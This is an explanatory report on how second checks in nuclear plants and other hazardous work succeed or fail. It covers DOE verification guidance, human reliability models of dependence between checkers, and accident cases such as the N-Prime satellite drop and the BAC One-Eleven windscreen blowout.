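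The cooling-water valve on pump A, set three turns open, needs a joint check because recounting the turns would lose the setting. The verifier must confirm that the performer has the right valve, that the procedure requires three turns, and that the performer counts them correctly. If there is a flow reading, it should agree with the result. The facility may be able to avoid the joint check by marking the required position on the valve stem with a label or a scribed line, as DOE suggests. The verifier can then check the position later and independently, without moving the valve.

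### Checking a valve without moving it

Verification should leave the equipment as it was, but the best way to check a manual valve's position is to turn it. DOE therefore has verifiers turn it only in the closing direction. A closed valve will not move, but an open one will move slightly, and the verifier then returns it to its original position. Verifiers never test a closed valve by trying to open it, because even a slight opening could pressurize the pipe downstream or release something hazardous into it.

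The test cannot distinguish a half-open valve from a fully open one, and a valve that has seized open feels closed because it will not move. DOE recommends also checking the stem or position indicator where possible. However, it does not consider the relative height of the stem reliable on its own, and even a mechanical indicator may be wrong after maintenance or a period of normal use.

The verifier also cannot use the hand test on a valve with a danger tag, because nobody may operate the valve while the tag is there. She can confirm that the tag is on the right valve and compare the position written on it with the procedure, but she has to rely on other evidence, such as the pressure in the line, for the valve's actual position. This is a real weakness, because DOE wants an independent check every time someone installs a lockout, and an error could kill a mechanic who is relying on the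 tag.

### Calculating the same number twice

Some second checks cover calculations instead of equipment. A reactor's control rods absorb neutrons, so withdrawing them brings the chain reaction closer to sustaining itself. Before a startup, staff calculate the estimated critical position, which is how far out the rods should be when the reaction becomes self-sustaining. According to DOE, in at least two incidents an error in this calculation went undetected until the startup was under way. The operators shut the reactors down when they found a discrepancy, which an investigation later traced to the calculations.

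DOE responded by directing all its reactor facilities to perform two independent calculations. This is a much stronger check than having a second person read through the first calculation. A reader who follows the performer's reasoning may accept the same mistake, such as a figure copied from the wrong table, whereas someone who does the calculation from scratch has to look the figure up. If the two answers differ, both people can see the discrepancy even if neither had any doubts.

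When a computer program does the arithmetic, DOE requires two people to determine the inputs independently. Running the program twice on the same inputs would only repeat the answer. Independent inputs guard against a misreading or a copying error but offer little protection against a fault in the program, which would affect both runs.

The responsible manager has to reconcile any difference between the two calculations before startup, so the comparison works as a hold point. Choosing one number or averaging the two is not enough, because the second calculation is no more likely to be correct just because it came later, and the average of a right answer and a wrong one is also wrong.

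### Lights, readings and tests that mislead

A verifier can often either walk to a component or read an instrument that should show its condition. DOE wants the verifier to check the component in person unless radiation, another hazard or some other overriding factor prevents it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was more permissive in 1984. It accepted control-room indications for one of the two verifications in certain cases, provided the indication was positive and someone observed it directly and documented it. Callaway lists direct and indirect checks as alternatives.

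DOE's examples show why an indirect check needs support from another kind of evidence.

| What the verifier sees | What it seems to show | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A position light | The valve is open, or closed | The sensor, the signal or the display can fail, and some of these failures have gone unnoticed for a long time |
| Normal flow and pressure | The valve is fully open | A partly open valve or another flow path can give the same readings |
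| Voltage on a circuit | A particular breaker is closed | Another power supply may be feeding the circuit |
| Good pump pressure in recirculation | The pump is ready for use | The test bypasses the main flow path and may leave out external cooling or backup lubrication pumps |

Operators can also draw the wrong conclusion from a light that is working correctly. After the relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, a light showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. A second operator would have seen the same light and probably drawn the same conclusion.

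Two people reading the same instrument can be less independent than one person using two methods. DOE recommends using more than one technique where possible, such as turning the valve and then checking the flow. Turning a valve by hand and reading a flow meter might mislead for largely unrelated reasons, so an error missed by one check has a fair chance of showing up in the other.

Functional tests give stronger evidence when they make the equipment do its real job, as a full-flow test does, without relying on the performer's view of where the valves are. A test that does not match the job well can miss faults. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, staff had wrongly assembled a valve that was supposed both to isolate the containment and to relieve a vacuum, so it could do neither properly. The periodic tests were also inadequate, and the reactor ran in this condition from May 1980 to February 1982,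 according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A record of passed tests may have made the valve look more trustworthy over those 21 months, even though each test had the same gap.

DOE lets a test replace an independent verification only if someone has shown conclusively that the test proves the components are in their required positions. In practice, showing this means tracing the test's flow path on a drawing and marking every valve that would make the test fail if it were in the wrong position. A verifier still has to check any unmarked valve in person.

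### What to do about a disagreement

A verifier who finds pump A's discharge valve shut when it should be open has to report it without moving it, because she may be reading the wrong line of the procedure or standing at pump B. DOE has the supervisor resolve the disagreement, for instance by checking the valve in person, and approve any change to its position.

A verifier who corrects valves herself could leave more of them in the wrong position than she found, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the performer leaves one valve in 100 in the wrong position, and the verifier notices nine out of ten of these errors but also wrongly faults one correct valve in 100. Over 10,000 valves, the performer leaves 100 wrong. The verifier finds 90 of them but also objects to 99 of the 9,900 that were right. If she changed every valve she objected to, she would fix 90 and spoil 99, leaving 109 wrong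 instead of the original 100. If she reports each disagreement and the supervisor judges all of them correctly, only the 10 she missed remain wrong.

A good verifier may raise far fewer false alarms than that. Even then, the more reliable the performers are, the larger the share of disagreements that come from the verifier's own errors. Letting verifiers correct what they find is therefore riskiest at a plant with excellent operators.

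Correcting a valve's position can also remove the evidence of an earlier mistake. In October 1983 an operator at Turkey Point went to lock two containment spray valves closed on Unit 3, which was shutting down for refuelling. The spray system cools the containment building after an accident. The valves on both units had identical tags and the same keys, and he mistakenly locked the valves on Unit 4 instead, which was running at power. He had not taken the tag-out sheet with him, so he did not sign it. The operator who replaced him went to Unit 3, found the valves open and closed them, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Unit 4's valves stayed closed for over 28 hours, until a monthly test happened to reveal them.

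The second operator was not acting as a verifier, and without a signature on the sheet he had little reason to be suspicious. But a verifier who did the same would have removed the only sign at Unit 3 that something had gone wrong elsewhere. If she had reported the open valves instead, the supervisor would probably have asked the first operator what he had closed.

In February 1984, one emergency cooling system at the FitzPatrick plant in New York was out for maintenance, and technicians set out to calibrate its turbine speed instrument. They reported that the instrument was more than 40% beyond the procedure's limit. Their supervisor looked into the odd result and discovered that they had been working on a different cooling system, which they had disabled. If they had recalibrated the instrument without reporting what they found, plant staff might have gone on believing that this second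 system was available.

The Callaway Energy Center applies the same reasoning to components that workers bump by accident. If the component may have changed position, workers must stop and notify the control room. They must not put it back themselves, because they may not know its correct position.

### What the newer rules change

In 2010, DOE replaced the order behind the 1993 guide with a new one on conduct of operations. The current version, approved in August 2026, keeps both kinds of verification but almost none of the guide's detail. A facility's operator has to establish what needs independent verification, in which situations, and how staff will perform and document it. The operator also has to establish the situations, "if any", that allow concurrent verification, and the method for it. "If any" preserves the guide's preference for independent verification, with concurrent verification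 as the exception.

The order contains no instructions on turning valves, relying on indicator lights or handling disagreements. It lists a 2019 handbook on implementing conduct of operations as a reference but does not make it mandatory. DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy has used a separate order for its own facilities since August 2025. That order contains the same five elements and also requires a table that, for each requirement, either cites the document implementing it or justifies leaving it out. A reviewer can use the table to confirm that a site has a verification procedure, but must read the procedure to judge whether it is adequate.

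Neither order contradicts the old guide, and a site could meet both orders by copying the guide's techniques into its procedures. The five elements would also allow a procedure that lets verifiers correct the errors they find. The verifier's response to the shut valve on pump A now depends on her site's written procedures and training.

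## What probability models say a second check is worth

DOE's guides and orders cover when to send a verifier to pump A, but they contain no estimate of how many valve errors she will find. Engineers who assess the risk of a whole plant need that estimate, because a pump left shut off is as useless in an emergency as a broken one. They get it from human reliability analysis. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016) quotes an engineering standard that defines this as a structured way to identify the failures people might cause and to estimate their probability "using data, models, or expert judgment". Estimates for second checks rely a good deal on expert judgment.

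### Putting a number on a mistake

The oldest method still in wide use is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), the notes for an earlier run of the same course, traces the method to 1950s research on human error in aircraft weapons systems at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. The consultancy Jensen Hughes (2020) traces the name to Alan Swain's 1964 Sandia report. Nuclear analysts use the version in Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, finalized in 1983.

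An analyst using THERP splits a job into tasks and draws them as a tree that forks at each task into success and failure. For pump A's discharge valve, the first fork is whether the performer leaves the valve in the right position. If he doesn't, the second fork is whether the verifier notices. The valve stays in the wrong position only if both people fail, so the analyst multiplies the probability of the performer's error by the probability that the verifier misses it.

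The arithmetic for estimating both probabilities is plainest in SPAR-H, a shorter method that the NRC uses. Its worksheet, which Kelly and Boring reproduce, starts from a failure probability of 0.001 for carrying out an action and 0.01 for a diagnosis, a task in which someone has to work out what is going on. The analyst then multiplies by factors for available time, stress, complexity, experience, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty and work processes. Low experience triples the figure for an action, so an inexperienced performer's failure probability is 0.003, or three wrong valves in 1,000 jobs. Barely adequate time multiplies the figure for a diagnosis by ten, so a hurried verifier might miss one wrong valve in ten, if deciding whether the valve is right counts as a diagnosis.

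Nobody measured these numbers at pump A, and THERP's figures are also rough. In the draft edition of the handbook, Swain and Guttmann (1980) drew on data from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries, the military, field studies and experiments with artificial tasks, as well as on expert opinion. They thought the results were adequate for judging the relative merits of different arrangements within one plant and for "gross comparisons among plants". That is suitable for the question here, which is whether one way of checking is much better than another.

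### What dependence does to the result

Multiplying 0.003 by 0.1 gives 0.0003, a tenfold improvement, but the multiplication is valid only if the two people's failures are unrelated. Kelly and Boring's course includes a case in which they were related. On the day before Thanksgiving in 1991, a physicist was setting up a radiotherapy machine to treat a man with cancer of the nasal septum. He picked up another patient's chart from beside the console and programmed the machine from the treatment card inside. He and a resident physician then checked the figures on that chart against the machine's printout. The figures matched, so the check did not reveal the mistake.

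As the treatment began, an onlooker asked how long it would take. The resident said about a minute and a half, and the physicist said more than 400 seconds. The resident checked the chart again and found the mistake, but by then the patient's lips had received an unintended dose. The formal check had compared a printout with the card it came from, so the two were almost certain to match. The onlooker's question exposed the mistake because the two men answered from different information. The physicist had presumably read his figure from the machine, while the resident knew roughly what this patient was due.

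THERP defines five levels of dependence, from a check like that one to a fully separate one. In the formulas below, k is the probability that the verifier misses an error when the performer's failure has no effect on her check. The last two columns use k = 0.1 and a performer error probability of 0.003.

| Dependence | Probability that the verifier misses the error | With k = 0.1 | Probability that a wrong valve remains |
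|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.100 | 0.00030 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.145 | 0.00044 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.229 | 0.00069 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.550 | 0.00165 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.000 | 0.00300 |

The formulas share one general form, which Yang and Park (2026) give in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. The verifier misses the error with probability a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence. One way to read this is that in a share a of the cases where the performer went wrong, whatever misled him is certain to mislead her too. In the remaining cases, she misses the error at her usual rate, k. At the five levels of dependence, a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1.

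The formulas also limit how much a verifier can achieve by being more careful. At high dependence, even a verifier who never missed an unrelated error would miss half of the performer's. At moderate dependence, a tenfold improvement in her unaided performance, from k = 0.1 to k = 0.01, lowers her miss rate only from 0.229 to 0.151. Reducing the dependence to low, with k still at 0.1, lowers it to 0.145. If the formulas are anywhere near right, a plant should work on separating verifiers from performers before trying to make the verifiers more careful.

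### Choosing a level

In SPAR-H, the analyst picks the level of dependence based on whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they are in the same location, and whether the second person has additional cues.

If the crew and location are the same and the actions are close in time, dependence is complete, with or without additional cues. Taken literally, this means that a colleague from the same shift who checks the valve right after the performer adds nothing. If she checks it later, dependence is high, or moderate if she also has an additional cue, such as a flow reading the performer did not use. For a different crew, dependence is moderate soon after the action and low later on, regardless of location or cues.

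These ratings broadly agree with DOE's advice to separate the verifier by time and distance. They also depend heavily on the analyst's judgment of whether a verifier from the performer's own shift belongs to the "same crew". The same immediate check leaves the probability of a wrong valve at 0.003 if the analyst decides the verifier does, but at 0.00069 if not, because dependence is then rated moderate.

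Practice varies in how much dependence is assumed between two people on the same crew. Kelly and Boring include a THERP exercise about a reactor coolant leak, in which a control room supervisor reads out the emergency procedure and an operator carries it out. The exercise assumes moderate dependence between the two. The SPAR-H table gives complete dependence for two members of one crew working together in one room.

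### Adding a third and fourth pair of eyes

Very few analysts would believe that three checks cut errors a thousandfold, even if one check cuts them tenfold. With k = 0.1 and full independence, three checkers would reduce the performer's error probability from 0.003 to 0.000003, or three wrong valves in a million jobs. But when a wrong valve has already passed two checks, either something about it is misleading or the checkers are relying on one another.

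The SPAR-H worksheet treats the third failure in a row as at least moderately dependent on the earlier ones, and the fourth as at least highly dependent. The performer's error is the first failure, so the rule starts to apply with the second checker. If the first checker is at low dependence and the others are at the rule's minimums, the second checker is at moderate dependence and the third is at high dependence.

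| | Probability that this checker misses the error | Wrong valves left per million jobs | If every checker were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performer alone | | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| After first checker | 0.145 | 435 | 300 |
| After second checker | 0.229 | 99 | 30 |
| After third checker | 0.550 | 55 | 3 |

Three checkers therefore leave a probability of about 0.000055 that a wrong valve goes undetected, about 18 times what it would be if their checks were independent. In a million jobs, the first checker finds 2,565 wrong valves and the third finds 45, for the same labor. If the work is dangerous enough, finding those 45 might still justify the third signature, but the improvement is far less than another tenfold.

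Boring and Gertman describe a related but stricter method for estimating how often control room crews misread a situation and then recover. A crew might recover through self-review, an extra crew member, the shift's technical adviser, a shift change or the emergency response center. The general rule is to count only the most certain of these, especially when the crew has less than an hour to act. An analyst may be able to justify more than one if the crew has several hours.

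In the same method, self-review counts as a safeguard against only two of the eight ways a crew can go wrong: overlooking a reading and skipping a step in the procedure. It gets no credit for catching a misunderstood instruction. Applying one dependence figure to every kind of error hides such differences, which matter more as checkers are added.

If one in ten of the performer's errors comes from a faulty drawing that all three checkers also use, 300 wrong valves per million jobs will remain however many people check against that drawing. The other 2,700 errors fall to about 49 under the SPAR-H rule. The total is about 350, more than six times the 55 in the table. A fourth checker with the same drawing could remove at most 49 errors, but one person comparing the drawing with the pipes could remove most of the other 300.

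### How much less careful two people can be

All these calculations assume that adding a second person doesn't change how careful each person is. People may put in less effort when they know someone else will look too, and laboratory experiments on shared checking have tried to measure how much less. Arithmetic can show how large the drop would have to be for two people to do no better than one.

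Suppose an inspector working alone finds a share d of the faults. Now suppose two inspectors examine the same work separately, each a little less carefully, and each finds a share e. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a given fault with probability (1 − e)². The pair finds more faults than the single inspector only if (1 − e)² is less than 1 − d, which means e must be greater than 1 − √(1 − d).

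For an inspector who finds 80% of faults alone, 1 − d is 0.2 and its square root is about 0.447, so each member of a pair has to find more than 55% for the pair to do better. Both can therefore lose nearly a third of their effectiveness before the second check stops helping. The margin is smaller when the single inspector is very good. Two people who each find 68% of faults match one who finds 90% alone, and two who each find 90% match one who finds 99%.

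Dependence further reduces how much the two people can slacken before the pair does worse than one careful person. With d still at 80%, using THERP's formulas in the same calculation raises the break-even from 55% to 59% at moderate dependence and to 69% at high dependence. At complete dependence the break-even is 80%, so any slackening makes the pair worse than one careful person.

The performer, too, may take less care because he expects a later check. At moderate dependence the verifier misses 0.229 of his errors, so his error rate could rise more than fourfold before the check stopped helping. At high dependence the verifier misses 0.55 of them. If the performer's error rate then doubles from 0.003 to 0.006, the rate of uncaught errors is 0.0033, slightly worse than with one careful person and no check.

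### What the formulas rest on

The values for a are the weakest part of all this. Yang and Park point out that THERP's levels of 5%, 14.3% and 50% had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Other, equally reasonable values give noticeably different answers. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, propose taking the midpoint between independence and the greatest possible dependence, then halving the distance to independence twice more. In the pump example, this gives miss rates of 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125 for high, intermediate and low dependence. The probability that a wrong valve remains is 0.00064 at their "low" level, almost as high as at THERP's "moderate", so a report that dependence was low means little without the values used.

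Their main complaint is that THERP can break the laws of probability. In their example, a plant is running 70% of the time, and its safety system is triggered with probability 0.04. Even if the system is triggered only while the plant is running, that can happen in no more than 0.04/0.7, or 5.7%, of the running time. THERP's complete dependence would make it 100%. (Herberger and Boring compare the 5.7% with a THERP range for both events happening together, which is a different quantity, but the conflict remains after correcting for this.)

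This is a problem for anyone building large computer simulations from these equations, but it does not affect the pump example. By Herberger and Boring's reasoning, the limit falls below 1 only when the second event is less likely than the first, and in that example the verifier's miss rate of 0.1 is far above the performer's error rate of 0.003.

They also object that THERP leaves out negative dependence, where one failure makes the next less likely. An operator who forgets to start pump A may take extra care over pump B. Similarly, a verifier may look twice at a label if the performer admits that he found it hard to read. THERP has no level for this, so it can undervalue a check in which the performer passes on his doubts.

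Jensen Hughes lists other familiar complaints, including that stress is the only performance factor in THERP and that the method has no model of how people think. The first complaint seems inconsistent with Swain and Guttmann's draft, which has a chapter on such factors, from work hours to bad labels. The second complaint is more serious for second checks. A verifier who can't see the valve properly and one who sees what she expects to see might both have a miss rate of 0.1, but better lighting would help only the first. The NRC has since collected human error data for a newer method, IDHEAS-G, from plant operations, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments, although expert judgment is still among its sources.

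### Estimating dependence from data

Yang and Park propose estimating *a* directly rather than choosing among five levels. They count how often people who failed at one action also failed at the next, then work out what value of *a* would produce that rate. If half the people who fail at the first action also fail at the second, and *k* is close to zero, *a* is about 50%.

The paper tests this on student operators raising a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power, because professional operators made too few errors on such a simple simulator to provide useful data. For the eight pairs of actions in the paper's table, estimates of the dependence parameter *a* range from 20% to 100%. All are above THERP's moderate dependence level, and two are at 100%, which is complete dependence.

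There are good reasons to doubt that these figures apply to verifiers, though if they did, most second checks would be worth much less than analysts assume. The same student performed both actions in every pair, so the results bear more on self-checking than on checking by someone else. The numbers are also tiny. In one of the two pairs with complete dependence, only one of the 16 students failed the first action, and that student also failed the second.

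The choice of k, the failure rate without dependence, probably also raises the estimates. Yang and Park could not get this rate from their data, so they used SPAR-H's 0.001. But the students failed the first action in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time, which suggests that many of them found the work hard. If a student's ordinary failure rate at the second action were 20%, the pair with the lowest estimate would show no dependence, and an estimate of 53% would fall to about 42%.

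The features associated with higher or lower dependence may be more useful than the dependence levels themselves. Yang and Park compared pairs of actions on six features. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the screen, which fits the advice to give a verifier a separate source of information. It was about 28 points higher when the two actions required different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that these pairs were often two halves of one task, such as a diagnosis and the resulting action, so a mistake in the first carried over into the second. The six features together explained only a little over a third of the variation, and they call the analysis preliminary.

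Estimating *a* for real verifiers would take two measurements. The first is *k*, which a plant could measure by introducing harmless faults that no performer had caused and counting how many the verifiers missed. The second, how often verifiers miss the errors that performers really make, is much harder to measure. When both people miss a wrong valve, the paperwork has both signatures and looks correct, so the error is found only through a later test or an accident.

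## What event reviews and accident investigations show

Errors that get past both people are usually discovered eventually, and the reports on them show how second checks fail in practice. In *Review of Mispositioned Equipment Events* (1994), Sanford Israel, of the NRC office that analyzed operating experience, gathered more than 190 cases from 1990 to 1993 in which equipment, mostly valves, was in the wrong position at American nuclear plants. About half came from reports the plants filed, and the rest from NRC inspectors.

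The NRC began the review after an event at the Catawba plant in South Carolina. In February 1990, instrument technicians closed the valves that connected three pressure sensors to the reactor's cooling system for maintenance. The work ended two weeks later, but nobody reopened the valves. On 20 March, operators filling the reactor vessel did not know the pressure was rising, because their gauges relied on the isolated sensors. The same sensors were supposed to open relief valves automatically. Relief valves on another system kept the pressure within acceptable limits. The NRC fined the plant's owner $100,000.

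Israel concluded that there "appears to be a breakdown in the independent verification process". He also judged that wrongly positioned equipment had little effect on safety across the industry, and he recommended no new initiatives. His conclusion about verification rests on few cases. Fewer than a dozen of the summaries in his appendix mention a second check, and he describes only five failed checks in detail. Those five are still worth studying because they failed in different ways.

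### Signed but not checked

At River Bend in Louisiana, NRC inspectors were watching a test of an emergency cooling pump when the performer handed the verifier the procedure, pointed to the switches to be verified, and asked for an independent verification. The plant's rules required the verifier to work without seeing or hearing the performer, but the performer did not seem to realize he had done anything wrong. His actions primed the verifier, and the inspectors knew about it only because they were in the room. In another River Bend case, a test fixture stayed on a neutron monitor for four months after an independent verifier had signed for its removal.

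When operators at the Summer plant in South Carolina switched from one set of cooling equipment to another, two of them signed for a chilled-water outlet valve that should have been open. About a week later, a worker noticed that a pump motor was too hot and found the valve closed. A second valve, which nobody should have touched, was open. The two valves were 15 feet apart and easy to identify. Israel treats this as a case of working on the wrong component, but he also suspects that the verifier signed falsely. Both may be true, since a verifier who never went to the valve could not have noticed the performer's mistake.

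At Turkey Point, one experienced operator recorded locking a fire-water valve closed, and a senior reactor operator recorded verifying it 17 minutes later. An NRC inspector then found the valve locked open, although the records showed a proper independent verification. In another Turkey Point case, inspectors found five valves closed that two operators had signed for as independently verified open. The operators said they had done the alignment together. The inspectors concluded that this broke the plant's procedures but not NRC requirements.

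At Braidwood in Illinois, a technician and a verifier set out to isolate a filter on Unit 2 but went into the valve room for Unit 1. When an operator later tried to change the filter on Unit 2, the filter came partly out of its housing and spilled contaminated water. The plant then counted the protective clothing and found that the verifier had not taken the several sets needed to check all the valves. It concluded that he had tried to check them from outside the contaminated area.

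At Comanche Peak in Texas, NRC inspectors found four feedwater isolation valves open after a test. According to the test record, an independent verifier had already confirmed that they were shut, although nobody had performed the earlier steps for restoring the system. A shift turnover sheet had a note that operators would close the valves after recharging some nitrogen cylinders. The verifier may have signed because he expected the valves to be shut later. The reactor operator at the controls did not know why they were open.

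An overheated motor, a spill and visiting inspectors exposed the errors in these cases. Nothing in the verification records had given anyone a reason to doubt them. The count of protective clothing was unusually good evidence because it was a by-product of doing the check. A verifier can sign a form without entering a contaminated room, but it is harder to enter the room several times without using several sets of clothing.

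### Why verifiers sign without looking

Investigators usually did not determine why a verifier had signed falsely. Israel suggests that some were in a hurry to restart the plant, some were bored after doing the same check many times, and some did not want to put on protective clothing. He adds that verifiers normally find the equipment in its correct position.

That last point helps explain the others. If a performer leaves three valves in 1,000 in the wrong position, a verifier who signs for every valve without leaving the control room will be right 997 times. Over a few hundred valves, her record may look no different from that of a colleague who visits each one. The colleague spends more time and often finds no errors. A supervisor who sees only completed forms cannot tell the two verifiers apart and may prefer the faster one.

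Skipped checks let more errors through, as dependence does in the probability models. Suppose a verifier misses one wrong valve in ten when she looks, but signs for one valve in five without looking. She misses all the errors in that fifth and a tenth of the errors in the rest, or 28% in total. That is worse than the 22.9% that THERP gives for moderate dependence. Even if she never missed an error when she looked, she would still miss 20%.

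The way plants organized the work also weakened some checks. Plant staff said the shift supervisor decided how to do the verification. If time allowed, a second person went out afterwards with a checklist, but if time was short, the verifier went along with the performer, which made the check less independent.

A verifier routinely accompanied instrument technicians because plants found it hard to write detailed troubleshooting procedures in advance. The verifier was supposed to watch everything the technician disconnected and make sure he reconnected it. One plant operator attributed half of its positioning errors to instrument staff, although their share was smaller in Israel's cases.

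### Reminders, markers and fewer checks

Most plants responded to these events by trying to change people's behavior. They disciplined those involved, held briefings and repeated the instruction to stop, think, act and review. Some changed the paperwork, for example by adding a space on a tag for the verifier's signature. Israel found that physical changes were less common. They included rings marking the correct position of partly open valves, covers over switches, and alarms that alerted the control room when safety equipment was unavailable.

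Discipline may deter someone from signing falsely, at least for a while. But the check remains tedious, and discipline doesn't help a verifier who looks and draws the wrong conclusion. An extra signature space has a similar weakness, because someone willing to sign without looking can sign twice. A marking ring makes a wrong valve position easier to see, and an alarm can reveal an error even if no verifier comes.

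The Summer plant had another failure in 2000, which the NRC included in a list of valve errors from 1998 to 2008. It closely resembles the pump A example. After a test, an operator failed to reopen the discharge valve of an emergency feedwater pump, then fitted the tab and red chain that meant "locked open". The verifier went to the valve but could not turn the handwheel far enough to feel whether the valve was open, partly because this type of wheel turns freely for some distance before it moves the valve. He wrongly concluded that the valve was open, and the pump's flow path stayed blocked from 4 August to 21 September.

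A reminder to check carefully might not have helped the verifier. The chain shaped what he expected to find and got in the way of the test that could have proved that expectation wrong. The plant's procedure already addressed this problem by requiring the verifier to be there before anyone locked the valve. Following it would have made the check less separated in time from the original work, but much more informative.

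Tags and position indicators do not always prevent errors. At Indian Point 3 in New York, an NRC inspector found a fully open valve tagged as shut. Plant staff believed that the operator had turned the wheel less than two turns, felt resistance and assumed that the valve was closed. The stem indicator showed that it was open, but operators had stopped trusting the indicator and a procedure change had removed any mention of it. The plant's staff then fitted permanent, reliable indicators.

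River Bend removed unnecessary verifications from its procedures, which is a less common step. It also marked the checks that had to be finished before work could continue and put the checks of the restored system in a separate section at the end. With fewer checks, verifiers have more time and may find it easier to take the remaining ones seriously. River Bend also planned to hold verifiers personally accountable, which is fairer once the plant has removed unnecessary checks.

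Israel gives no error counts from before and after any of these changes, so readers cannot tell from his review which remedy worked best. The argument for markers and alarms is that they depend less on the verifier's attention and willingness, which were usually suspected to have been lacking in these events.

### Three signatures under a satellite

A 2003 satellite accident shows that three signatures can add little assurance when nobody looks at the hardware. Lockheed Martin was building the weather satellite NOAA N-Prime in Sunnyvale, California, and NASA had spent an estimated $223 million on it. To reach an instrument, the crew had to tilt the satellite on a turnover cart. The satellite stood on an adapter plate that 24 bolts were supposed to hold to the cart.

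NASA's *NOAA N-PRIME Mishap Investigation* (2004) explains why the bolts were missing. Workers from another satellite program had removed them to convert the cart for their own use, then abandoned the conversion because the cart was tagged for an unrelated fault. They did not tell the N-Prime team, and company rules did not require them to, because each team was responsible for checking the cart before using it.

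The procedure required the team to "assure" that the cart was properly configured. On the morning of Saturday 6 September, the test engineer in charge did this by reading the paperwork from an earlier operation. The lead technician signed without checking the bolts. The quality inspector was on his way to another job when someone phoned him at about 6:30. According to the door log, he entered the room at 6:42, when the cart was essentially ready. He could have delayed the lift to inspect the cart, but he trusted the crew and stamped the form. The lift began at about 6:45.

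Around 40 minutes later, with the cart tilted to 13 degrees, the satellite slid off and fell about three feet to the floor. Nobody was hurt, but the satellite was badly damaged. The step had three signatures, but they were completely dependent in the terms of the probability models, because all three were based only on old papers that could not show what had happened to the cart since.

The crew also had several accidental chances to notice the missing bolts. Technicians wiped the plate with alcohol, passing over empty holes where bolt heads normally got in the way. The technician supervisor mentioned empty bolt holes, but the engineer dismissed the remark, possibly because he thought it referred to a different ring of 88 holes, half of which the crew had left empty on purpose. Some of the crew remarked that the operation had never gone so smoothly. They told investigators they were reluctant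 to stop work unless they were certain something was wrong.

A government inspection point should also have stopped the lift until a representative arrived. The team phoned him at home, and he agreed to let them go ahead without him. He arrived almost an hour after the satellite fell. He had previously been the contractor's product assurance manager, and NASA's board thought this familiarity might have made him less strict. The board was not sure his presence would have prevented the accident. He had watched the turnover operation 20 to 25 times but had never seen anyone bolt the plate to the cart.

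The board found that people routinely signed without checking and that supervisors allowed it. Government inspectors had already written many reports about improper stamps, but nobody had made sure the practice stopped. The program had also cut quality assurance, leaving three inspectors to cover two satellite projects. An inspector who arrives late and has another job waiting is under pressure to trust that the work was done correctly instead of checking it.

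NASA's board recommended banning people from signing for work they had no personal knowledge of. It also recommended that procedures define words such as "assure" and "verify" and require a separate sign-off for each step of a repeatable task. The definitions may be the most useful of these changes, because someone can "assure" a configuration from a file, but it is much harder to count 24 installed bolts without looking at the cart.

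### A job that needed no second inspection

The 1990 British Airways windscreen accident involved a different problem, because nobody skipped a required check. On 10 June, a BAC One-Eleven was climbing through 17,300 feet when its left windscreen blew out. The captain was pulled halfway through the opening, and cabin crew held on to him while the co-pilot landed. All 87 people on board survived.

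A shift maintenance manager had replaced the windscreen alone on a night shift, between about 3 and 5 a.m. According to the *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), 84 of the 90 bolts he fitted were about 0.026 inches too narrow. A stores supervisor had told him which type the windscreen needed, but he decided to replace the old bolts with what he thought were identical ones. He chose them by comparing an old bolt by eye with bolts in a badly lit store instead of looking up the part number.

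British rules required a second inspection of flight controls and, on newer designs, of "Vital Points", where a single assembly error could cause a catastrophe. The Civil Aviation Authority did not count parts held by many fasteners as Vital Points. That exclusion makes sense if the bolts fail separately, because the windscreen needed far fewer than 90 to resist the cabin pressure. But one person had chosen nearly all of them from the same drawer, so a single mistake weakened 84 bolts at once. The spare bolts therefore gave little protection, just as extra checkers add little if they all use the same faulty drawing.

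The AAIB found that an independent final inspection would have had a high probability of catching the error. This is plausible because the narrower bolts had smaller heads, which sat too deep in their holes and left a visible gap around the edge. In good light, an inspector could have compared them with the correct bolts in the adjacent windscreen. The old bolts alone would have been a poor standard for comparison, because most of them were too short.

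The manager also had a chance to catch his own mistake. The next night, hours before the first aircraft took off, he changed a windscreen on another One-Eleven and noticed that its bolts were a different type from the ones he believed he had used. He explained the difference away by deciding that the two aircraft must have been built to different standards. A second person would have had less reason to defend the earlier choice.

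The aircraft also flew without a pressure test, because the rules did not require one. The AAIB recommended reviewing whether engineers should certify their own safety-critical work when no functional check follows. It recommended reviewing the interpretation of "Vital Points" as well, so the regulator had to reconsider what belonged on the list.

Even a good list may not help if nobody records that a job was done. On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 near Portland, Oregon. Citing the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, Manufacturing Dive (2025) reported that workers had removed four bolts during repairs at Boeing's factory and apparently never put them back. The plug had gradually moved upward on earlier flights. Eight people had minor injuries, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door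 Plug Final Report*.

Boeing employees exchanged a photograph that showed the refitted plug with at least three bolts missing and insulation covering the location of the fourth, Airport Technology reported. The evidence was therefore available before the aircraft left the factory, much like the empty holes under N-Prime. The safety board faulted Boeing's quality processes for missing the problem and for failing to document everyone who had worked on the plug, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*. Poor records weaken later inspections because inspectors have no reason to check a repair they don't know about.

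### What the reports leave out

An accident report describes a check that failed or was missing. If the N-Prime inspector had counted the bolts and found none, the crew would have fitted them and nobody would have investigated. A large collection of these reports can therefore show how checks fail, but not what share of checks fail.

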